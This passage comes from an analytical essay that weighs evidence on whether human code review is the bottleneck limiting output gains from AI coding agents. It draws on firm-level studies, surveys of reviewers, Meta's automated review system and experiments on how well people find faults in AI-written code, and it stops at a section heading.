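The August version reports that a larger share of code updates needed revisions and that reviewers wrote more comments. According to Woodruff, the November version reports 38.6 percent more comments per change. Pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5 percent longer.

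Firms responded by shifting labour from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that coding labour fell by 22.7 percent and review labour rose by 43.4 percent. The 26 percent cap in the equal-weight example applies only if labour can't shift this way. If human effort at a stage rose by 43 percent, unlimited code would raise that stage's output by 81 percent instead. A researcher can make the same shift by using the hours that agents save on writing code to check more results.

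Pull requests rose by almost as much as review labour, so reviewers apparently spent only about 6 percent more labour on each one. Active reviews took 58.5 percent longer, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless much of the extra time was spent waiting for replies or for a reviewer busy with other changes. The 6 percent is rough, because the figures behind it may not cover exactly the same work, but it suggests that 58.5 percent is a poor estimate of how much longer a researcher would need to read an agent's result.

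### A longer wait doesn't necessarily mean less output

Suppose a team submits ten pull requests a day and reviewers approve each one after two days. At any time, 20 are waiting. If approval slows to three days and stays there, 30 will be waiting. The team loses one day's output during the change, but reviewers then approve ten a day as before. So even if the wait grows by 56 percent, reviewers may still eventually approve everything.

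Review limits output in the long run if the backlog keeps growing, if people abandon changes because nobody reviews them, or if they hold back work because they know it will wait for review. Slow approval can also reduce output because a change that waits for a week is more likely to conflict with newer code. Telling these cases apart would require tracking whether the gap between pull requests submitted and merged keeps growing.

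In the November version, Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If reviewing continues at its current pace, Woodruff reports, software output in the simulation is 57.8 percent higher by 2031 and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent, leaving firms producing 2.8 times as much as they would at the current pace of review.

The simulation shows how large the effect would be if the model is right, but it can't test whether review is what limits output. Chen and Stratton built the model so that faster coding and changes in code quality can produce a review bottleneck. If review became fast, another task might hold up the software, depending on which other tasks the model includes and how quickly they can grow.

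Tasks other than review may also limit how much finished work comes out. DX (2026), which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, cites Microsoft research in which engineers spent about 14 percent of their time writing code. The rest went on review, testing, documentation, working out requirements and other tasks. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would raise output by at most 16 percent, even if reviews took no longer than before. The November estimate for resolved issues is a 14 percent rise. Given how engineers divide their time, one would expect a small rise in finished work with or without a review bottleneck.

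By the same arithmetic, if review takes another 10 to 15 percent of the week, the range Monperrus cites, making both coding and review instant would raise output by roughly 32 to 41 percent. That is a worthwhile gain, but to reach 341 percent, firms would also have to speed up much of the remaining work or hire more people to do it.

### Other explanations for the gap

Agents may write worse first drafts, so each finished change takes more attempts. The increase in revisions is consistent with this, and in Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects the quality of drafts as well as their number. If so, better agents would also reduce the load on reviewers, contrary to the strict claim. However, at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-written pull requests didn't need more rounds of review, although they took about 20 percent longer from first human review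 to merge.

Woodruff views the slowdown favourably. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November data, and Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending the code back. That may be right, but bug reports would also have stayed stable if agents' code was no worse to begin with, or if users hadn't yet found the faults. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor measure of outages.

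One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written commits had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens the queue even if nobody reads more slowly, because fewer people are allowed to approve each change. This is one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. Even without a rule, the choice of reviewers is limited because they usually have to know the code. According to Woodruff, 82.8 percent of reviews were done by someone already familiar with the code, compared with 17.2 percent if firms had picked reviewers at random. New reviewers would therefore help only after they had learned the system.

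Demirer distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck in an interview with Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Some are technical tasks that people must do because AI is bad at them. Others come from workflows that companies designed before AI, which they can change, for instance by cutting the paperwork around approvals. A researcher who directs agents alone has no company approval process, so slower approval in companies may overstate the researcher's problem. But the work still needs someone who understands it, and the researcher may be the only such person.

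Developers can finish software that hardly anyone wants. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces and found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Total use of new apps didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces.

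Poor quality, users' limited time, or the difficulty of finding a new app among so many could explain this. The economists can't distinguish between these explanations. Faster code review wouldn't increase use much in any of these cases. Demand may matter inside firms too, because a team can only resolve issues that someone thought worth writing down. The equivalent in research would be agents that correctly answer questions nobody is interested in. The researcher could check every result and still not have much more to publish.

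Agents tend to write longer code than people do, so counting lines of code exaggerates the gain at the coding stage. This can't fully explain why the gains shrink at later stages, because they also shrink between commits and releases, and they shrink with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Release counts are imprecise too, since one release may contain ten new features or a single correction. If agents let developers put more into each release, counting releases understates what users receive.

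A blogger who reviewed the GitHub paper under the same title, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects to treating programming as an orderly sequence from lines of code to releases, because programmers don't work in order and a single commit often changes fifty files. But the blogger finds the sequence useful for showing where human gatekeeping and coordination slow work down. The GitHub study leaves out company-internal software. Chen and Stratton's data cover such software, and resolved issues lagged behind code there too, so the gap doesn't depend on counting public releases.

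Research output would be even harder to count. An agent can turn one experiment into thirty plots, and a paper may need only two of them. That drop would look like a severe bottleneck even if the researcher had checked all thirty in an hour.

Firms may need time to reorganise before faster coding leads to more finished software. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted AI up to 2021 tended to lose productivity before they gained any. They attribute the losses to the disruption of adjusting, one sign of which was a build-up of half-finished goods. The closest equivalent in software would be a build-up of unmerged pull requests.

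Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in presenting disappointing results as temporary. But *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, similarly concludes from a field experiment that having AI does not mean knowing where in the business to use it. If the gap exists mainly because firms have not yet reorganised, it should shrink as they do, even with the same tools. The November estimates show more finished work than the August ones, but better agents could have produced the same increase without any change in the firms.

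### What happened when Meta automated some reviews

Meta has partly tested whether review is what limits output by letting software do some of the reviewing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the growth in code per developer that Houck reported there. It attributes more than 80 percent of the increase in changes per developer to agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

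Meta responded with RADAR, a system that can approve some changes without a human reviewer. Most agent-written changes must pass three checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, a machine-learning model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident, and an AI reviewer reads the code. A change that fails any check goes to a person. For approved types of automated change, Meta expanded eligibility from the lowest quarter of risk scores to the lowest half. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them.

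The median time a change spent waiting for or undergoing review was 35 percent shorter with RADAR than with human reviewers. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by more than 330 percent, but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long. Meta's engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed ones caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects the safest changes, so both rates would probably be low even if its reviews added nothing. The people who built RADAR also wrote the evaluation.

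These results show that a company can shorten the wait for part of its work. Adams and colleagues measured the speed of individual changes, so their data don't show whether the shorter wait led Meta to finish more software. They also don't report whether human reviewers cleared their remaining work faster once RADAR had taken over the easier part.

A researcher could sort agents' results by risk in the same way, checking a new analysis closely and letting through a change to a plot's colours. But the risk would be hard to estimate. Meta can see which past changes caused incidents, whereas a wrong result in a research project may have no effect that the researcher notices.

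## What do reviewers do when more arrives than they can read?

Suppose a researcher can properly check 16 results a day and the agents deliver 32. The researcher can read for twice as long or skim each result in half the time. They can also check 16 and approve the rest without comment, use the rest unchecked, let them pile up, or hand them to software. Only reading for longer gives every result a proper human check, and the researcher can do that only until they run out of hours in the day.

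Reviewers in software teams have the same options, but their records don't clearly show which one they chose. A written comment suggests that someone read at least part of the change. A silent approval, meaning a human approval without a comment, may come from a reviewer who never opened the change, skimmed it, or read every line and found nothing wrong.

### How one company handled three times as many changes

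The most detailed record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, in which Hao He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for coding tools without limiting their use, and developers reached the goal in the tenth month.

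By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a substantive review, defined as having at least one human-written comment, fell from 39 to 21 percent.

The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The figures are approximate, and the AI reviews overlap with the other rows.

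| What the pull request received | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviewing than before, even though the shares fell. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds overall and by roughly a tenth per reviewer. But only about 26 of the 210 additional pull requests drew a human comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

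Those three commented reviews a month can't take up all of a reviewer's time. By the end, the average active developer was also opening 44 pull requests a month, and the company's target counted merged pull requests, not reviews. Reviewers could probably have commented on more if they had produced less code themselves. The figures therefore reflect how much attention people gave to reviewing under that target, and reviewers may have been able to do much more.

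The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of how carefully people review. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out a missing error check, a person who agrees has nothing to add. Software reviewed 84 percent of changes, so this may explain some of the fall in human comments, but it can't explain why no person reviewed 32 percent of changes.

That 32 percent leaves out any reading that the developer who directed the agent did before submitting the change. For a researcher working alone, that reading is the only human check. The company's figures show how quickly review by a second person can decline, but not how well people check their own agents' work.

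Review at the company became slower as well as less thorough. Hao He and colleagues measured the time within which 90 percent of changes went from the first commit to the end of review. It rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. For changes that received a substantive review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall time fell because more changes skipped written feedback, not because reviewers gave it faster.

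### Why a steady revert rate doesn't settle the question of quality

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, though one would expect it to rise if thinner review let more faults through. Hao He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but both measures could have missed a smaller or slower decline.

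A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing the fault. Agents make repairs easier, so developers may now repair faults that they would once have reverted. For the average developer, bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while pull requests of all types rose to 1.8 times. This could mean that new code had more faults or that developers were clearing a backlog of old ones. The researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell which. Part of the increase may also be an artefact of classification, because they sorted changes largely by title and AI tools write more uniform titles.

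Even a large effect of review would barely change the overall revert rate. Suppose developers revert 2 percent of changes that receive a substantive review and 3 percent of all others. When the share with a substantive review falls from 39 to 21 percent, the overall revert rate rises from 2.6 to 2.8 percent. Ordinary month-to-month variation could easily hide that increase, even though changes without a substantive review are one and a half times as likely to be reverted.

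Rapid growth also makes the revert share look lower. The number of pull requests at this company grew by nearly 30 percent every three months on average. If reverts typically came three months after the faulty change, each month's reverts would relate to the smaller number of changes made three months earlier, and the revert share would look more than a fifth lower than it would with steady volume. Most reverts probably come sooner than that, so the distortion should be smaller.

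There may also be a less worrying explanation: review rarely caught the kind of fault that leads to a revert, so dropping it had little effect on reverts. The company's data can't distinguish this from a real but hidden loss of quality. A researcher would have even less evidence, because the nearest equivalent of a revert is the correction or retraction of a paper, which can take years.

### What reviewers report about their own reading

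Reviewers can report skimming that records can't show. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), picking most of them for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request there, and analysed 2,590 responses from July and August 2026.

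The table gives some of the results. The last two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding and leave out people who saw no difference. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so each comparison is based on about 240 to 320 answers.

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
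| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

More than a third of reviewers say they fall short of their own standard at least half the time. Some of the pressure comes from colleagues waiting for approval. One interviewee said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Fatigue may add to the problem. In the survey, 56 percent of respondents agreed that review drains them more than before, and 24 percent disagreed. Similarly, 53 percent said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19 percent said they did not.

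Descriptions of changes have improved even though more authors can't explain what they submit. Agents writing the descriptions would explain this, because an agent can describe a change well even if the author doesn't understand it. Reviewers used to save time by reading experienced colleagues' work less closely. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's code, because a colleague's good record no longer shows how carefully they checked this change. A researcher directing agents is in the author's position, so if they can't explain a result, they probably haven't finished checking it.

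People have responded more by choosing what to read than by reading for longer. When Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about changes in how they allocate their attention, 57 percent of 616 respondents said they were selective about what they looked at within a change. Forty-one percent said they decided at the outset whether to review a change in depth, wait for the author or skip it, and 34 percent said they set aside more time. Respondents could choose several answers.

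That first decision often depends on what comes with the change. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were more likely to postpone reviewing an agent's pull request, pass it to someone else or reject it if it carried reviewability debt, such as a missing rationale. They also wanted a limited scope and an author who answers questions. A reviewer can therefore leave a pull request unreviewed because it doesn't seem worth the time, which is different from accepting it unread.

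These are people's impressions, and only about 9 percent of those invited gave usable answers. The interviews and the survey also disagree in places. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes came back, while survey respondents reported both problems less often than before AI. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads run into these problems more, so the extra burden may fall mainly on a minority. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, or 15 to 25 percent of a 40-hour week. The older estimate was 10 to 15 percent, but the survey went only to people who had recently reviewed something.

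The LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, which CodeRabbit sponsored, suggests the same gap between reviewing and understanding. In it, 82 percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58 percent said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests.

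### How often agents' changes go unreviewed in public repositories

Public repositories show more clearly which changes went without review. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review on 61 percent of them. People took part in reviewing only 16 percent. Much of this reflects where the agents were working rather than large-scale skipping by reviewers. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29 percent of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of the people's. People took part in reviewing almost the same share of each, 30.1 percent for agents and 30.8 percent for people.

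Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14 percent, the steady rate for human-written ones. Maintainers may have learned from bad experiences, or agents may have spread from personal experiments to projects with stricter habits. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and about three-quarters of those policies required human involvement.

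Such rates depend heavily on definitions. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 14 percent of human-written pull requests received no human review, while Duma and colleagues found 69 percent. One likely reason is that Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. Agarwal and colleagues also counted only merged pull requests, and the two teams studied different repositories. The gap between the two teams' figures is far larger than the gap between agents and people in either team's recent figures.

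Reviews can become less careful even as people review a larger share of changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public repositories during the first seven months of 2025. Between the early and late periods of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. Yet the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

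Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they were working through a backlog, or they had grown used to approving. They favour habituation, because reviewers with good reason for more trust would still inspect the code as closely. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers would find fewer faults even if they looked just as hard, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. They may still have approved more of the agents' code because it had improved.

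Both trends can be real, though Agarwal and colleagues present theirs as the opposite of Yu's. The fall in unreviewed changes began around when Yu's data end. A project can also start requiring human review of every agent-written change while each reviewer writes less, in which case more changes would be reviewed, but less thoroughly.

### Why agents' changes often merge faster

Speed seems to be another sign of careless review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), an early analysis of public repositories, found that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed about ten times as fast as people's, but it leaves open whether anyone had examined them meaningfully. More balanced samples show a smaller gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with as many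 by people, drawn from the same stages of the same Python projects. Pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average, but the difference was clear only for Copilot and Codex, and it was small.

Much of the advantage may come from the tasks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that agents often get narrow, well-defined jobs, such as updating documentation, which reviewers can assess quickly. Pull requests from both Copilot and Codex merged faster than people's, but Copilot's drew more comments and Codex's drew fewer, so a faster merge doesn't always mean less discussion. In many projects, the person who started the agent also reviews its work, so the change doesn't have to wait for a colleague.

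Merge times also leave out everything that never merges. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines, 41 percent of agents' pull requests merged, compared with 80 percent of people's. Almost all the agents' pull requests came from Devin, Cognition's coding agent. When someone other than the author had approved a change, it merged 95 to 96 percent of the time, whether an agent or a person wrote it. Without such an approval, 61 percent of people's changes still merged, mostly because people merged their own, compared with 12 percent of agents' changes.

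So in those repositories, people were more likely to skip a colleague's approval when merging their own work than when merging an agent's. An agent's change needed someone to take an interest in it, and often nobody did. If reviewers merge the easy 41 percent immediately and leave the rest, the average merge time will be short even if nobody rushes. A researcher who ignores most of the agents' results and quickly accepts the obviously good ones would produce the same statistics.

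### Slower reviews or thinner ones?

Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and drew more comments after firms adopted agents, so reviewers were apparently working harder on each change. This seems to contradict what Hao He and colleagues found at a single company, where the share of changes with any human comment fell by nearly half.

Part of the difference could come from averaging. The average number of comments per change can rise while fewer changes receive any, if the remaining discussions get longer. But the share of changes receiving comments at the company fell from 39 to 21 percent, so each commented change would need about 2.6 times as many comments to raise the average by the 38.6 percent that Chen and Stratton estimate. Hao He and colleagues found that AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones, so averaging can explain only a little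 of the difference.

Comments by software could matter more. At the company, review bots wrote about half of all comments, and Hao He and colleagues excluded them. Any count that included some bot comments would rise as firms adopted AI reviewers, even if people wrote no more than before. Bot comments can't be the whole explanation either, because Chen and Stratton also found that firms put more human labour into review.

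Company policy affects which options reviewers have. In another survey reported by LeadDev, 57 percent of organisations require manual human review of all AI-generated code. Under such a rule, a reviewer can't skip a change, so extra volume leads to longer queues, longer hours or silent approvals. The company with the doubling target eventually let some changes bypass the queue through AI review and automatic approval. Its target also rewarded merging. A rule that only senior engineers may approve AI-generated code, like the one Chen and Stratton heard of, would probably slow reviews and produce more comments.

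The kind of firm matters too, mainly because it determines how much extra code arrives. The firms Chen and Stratton studied had about 36 percent more pull requests, while the company had 210 percent more. Review labour rose by 43 percent at the firms, and the company had 50 percent more reviewers and about 67 percent more changes with human comments. These measures differ, but they suggest that organisations can expand human review by roughly half. That is enough to keep up with a 36 percent increase in pull requests, even if each takes a little more work, but far too little when the number triples.

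The best explanation of the clash is probably that reviewers first spend more time reading, then cut back on reading when the extra time is no longer enough. The company's history fits this explanation, since delays grew through 2025 and then eased as more changes went through without a substantive review. One company's history can't show that the sequence is general, but Chen and Stratton's data could test it. If it is, the share of changes with a human comment should have fallen most at the firms where pull requests grew most.

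Reviews can also be both slow and thin, because most of the delay may be time spent waiting rather than reading. The public reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed took longer to respond and wrote less when they did. NetForemost, a software company, cites similar figures from Faros, which sells engineering analytics, showing that with high AI adoption median review time rose by 441 percent and 31 percent more pull requests merged without human review. But Osmani notes that developers in the same data also merged considerably more pull requests overall, so the share merged without review may have risen by less than 31 percent or even fallen.

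Handing reviews to software can shorten the delay, at least when it is measured per line of code. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), review time per 1,000 lines fell by 2.5 days in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually and by 4.5 days in those that moved quickly to agents. Projects that had rushed to adopt the earlier generation of AI reviewers had no significant change in speed and showed more signs of poor reviewing practice. But time per line can fall simply because changes get longer. A one-day wait works out to ten days per 1,000 lines for a 100-line change but only five for a 200-line change, even though both waited equally long.

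The size of the increase is probably the most useful part of the comparison for a researcher. Someone who goes from one agent to two may be able to check everything by reading for more of the day, but going from one to ten is a larger jump than the company faced, and a researcher can't add reviewers by asking colleagues in the next team. Unless the researcher logs what they checked and how, nobody will be able to tell afterwards which results they read closely and which they only glanced at.

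## How well do people find faults in agent-written code?

In experiments from before AI agents, people inspecting code while working alone usually found fewer than half of its faults, and inspectors generally found fewer when they read faster. Only a handful of experiments have tested how well people judge AI-written code.

### How fast people can read code

Michael Fagan of IBM published the first formal method for code inspection in 1976. According to Monperrus, the method had several stages, from planning to a follow-up on the corrections, and took up to 3 percent of a project's total effort. Researchers later compared how fast inspectors read with how many faults they found.

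*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, collects several comparisons of inspection speed and faults found. Basili and Perricone found that when inspectors sped up from 50 to 200 lines an hour, the faults they found fell from 1.6 to 0.6 per 100 lines. Russell found an even sharper drop between 150 and 750 lines an hour. In Ebenau and Strauss's data, inspectors found 1.3 faults per 100 lines in hasty inspections and 2.0 in unhurried ones.

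By Basili and Perricone's figures, reading 1,000 lines at the slow speed takes 20 hours and finds 16 faults, while reading them at the fast speed takes five hours and finds six. The fast reader finds more faults per hour (1.2 against 0.8) but leaves at least ten more in the code. Fast reading may suit someone looking for faults across a large program, but not a researcher who needs one particular result to be right. Speed may not explain the whole difference, because inspectors probably read simple code faster, and simple code has fewer faults.

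*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) gives the share of faults that reviewers found, which partly avoids this problem. In one organisation, developers reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14 percent of the faults. Colleagues inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68 percent. The colleagues also hadn't written the code, so the slower pace can't explain the whole difference.

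At 200 lines an hour, the 15-minute check in the earlier worked example covers 50 lines. Reviewing the 12,000 lines that ten agents produced for the Bernstein project in one afternoon would take 60 hours.

Careful reading has no single maximum speed. Inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) read about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments, and still found a reasonable number of faults compared with an earlier study. They used checklists that directed them to certain parts of the code, so they could read the rest faster, but this works only if the faults are in the parts the checklists cover.

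Review is also more effective for smaller changes, according to two studies cited in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). The paper also quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 usually too large. But Monperrus cites a study at Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews there did not catch deep faults in a program's logic and were mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping the code easy to maintain.

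### How much one careful reader misses

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reviews laboratory experiments on software inspection. In most of them, people working alone caught 40 percent or fewer of the faults. In one, by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals caught 23 percent of the planted faults, teams of three caught 44 percent, and the best team caught 63 percent. In Panko's own experiment, which used spreadsheets, individuals caught 63 percent and teams of three caught 83 percent.

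A second or third reader helps, but only so much, evidently because some faults are hard for everyone to see. If three people each catch 23 percent of the faults and their misses are unrelated, they should catch 54 percent together, but the actual figure was 44 percent. For the spreadsheets, the same calculation gives 95 percent, and the actual figure was 83 percent.

People who direct many agents often have no one else review their pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories of organisations that develop AI. Among people running fleets of agents, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone else fell below 30 percent, which was lower than for other developers, both those who used AI and those who didn't.

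The spreadsheet experiments are probably the closest to checking a research analysis, because a wrong formula produces a number that looks like any other. Panko found no evidence that looking over a spreadsheet to see if it seems reasonable substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. A researcher who accepts a result because the plot looks right is doing much the same thing. Experience may not help much either. In an experiment by Galletta and colleagues that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones.

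### Experiments on AI-written code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares its survey with eight earlier studies of how people trust, check or review AI-generated code. Only one of the eight measured how often reviewers accept wrong code.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues had 385 participants review a code change and accept or reject a suggested revision to it. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or by AI had no statistically supported effect.

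In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) directly measured how often programmers find faults, though in single lines of code rather than whole changes. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the result doesn't meet a stated condition. For example, one function returned the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. A faulty assertion for it looked reasonable but rejected correct results when a shared element appeared twice in the first list.

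Each programmer judged ten assertions, about half of them faulty, in 45 to 60 minutes. The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about the same for both, roughly four out of five.

Suppose a researcher judged 100 agent results, ten of them wrong, with the same accuracy. The researcher would accept about 67 of the 90 good results and five of the ten wrong ones. The check would lower the share of wrong results from 10 percent to about 7 percent among those accepted, but the researcher would also send back 23 good results.

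The functions were short exercises and the models are several generations old, so faults in an agent's work today may be harder to see. But a researcher can also run the code, look at the data behind a result and ask the agent for another test, which could make faults easier to find.

### Whether plausible code lowers suspicion

Reviewers seem to be more cautious when they know AI wrote the code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65 percent of 239 practitioners said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one.

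In experiments, the label has had weaker effects than these answers suggest. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners who each reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, including about 15 seconds (60 percent) longer for one complex 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length, which suggests they did not read more closely, although many said they had.

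The files averaged 77 lines and the sessions lasted at most ten minutes, so even a reviewer who used the full time read about 460 lines an hour. Khojah and colleagues planted faults but did not measure how many of them the reviewers found, so it isn't clear whether looking longer helped. It may have, since an earlier eye-tracking study that the paper cites found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults.

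In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted faults. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how they rated the code or its author. A senior job title slightly raised the ratings of identical code, so the engineers were evidently judging the code partly by its author's seniority.

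The researchers did not report how many faults people found in the experiment. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with planted faults, so the researchers began to require at least one. Some of these engineers may have seen a fault and not bothered to write it down.

Agents usually supply a fluent explanation with their code, which may have an effect similar to that of a job title. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations did not improve programmers' judgement overall. With poor explanations, programmers were more confident than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of five) and less accurate than with good ones. This is the best experimental support for the idea that polish makes reviewers less suspicious, though it concerns the explanations more than the code itself.

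### Redundant code and friendly reviewers

People often cite *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agent-written code misleads reviewers. The study looked for new functions that do the same job as an existing function with different code. Such duplicates pass tests, but a developer may later fix one copy and overlook the other.

For each pull request, Huang and colleagues used a language model for code to turn each new and existing function into a list of numbers that represents what it does. They then recorded the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one. Across 617 pull requests in one project, this score averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. A pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a high score, so the gap could partly reflect a difference in how many functions agents and people added.

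Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on comments from 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's work, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers infer that reviewers tend to overlook redundancy.

The data don't show whether reviewers noticed the duplicates, because nobody checked and the two measurements cover different sets of pull requests. A reviewer can point out a redundant function politely, and may see no reason to get angry with software. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* tells readers that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, but Huang and colleagues did not measure that in their study.

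It is also uncertain whether agents need more reminders about existing code than people do. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) tested the prediction that as a project grows, reviewers have to point agents to code outside the change more often, and more so than people. The number of such comments rose with project size for both agents' and people's pull requests, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak.

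GitHub's advice to search the project for an equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function is still sensible. Its guide suggests spending two minutes of a ten-minute review on this search and three on tracing the most important piece of logic from input to output. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour can read about 33 lines in ten minutes, so for most changes the guide helps reviewers choose what to read.

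### Checking code without having written it

Someone who receives finished code has to work out why each part is there and which alternatives failed, which they would have learned by writing it themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 59 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Most of them also said agents reduced their workload overall, so the effort of reviewing doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit.

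*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which developers with coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less well. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, they lost most of their advantage.

The experiment measured understanding and later work, not fault-finding. But a reviewer who doesn't understand the code can catch only surface faults. The same probably applies to a researcher directing five agents, who may know exactly what each experiment was for but not how the agent handled missing data.

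### When faults are rare

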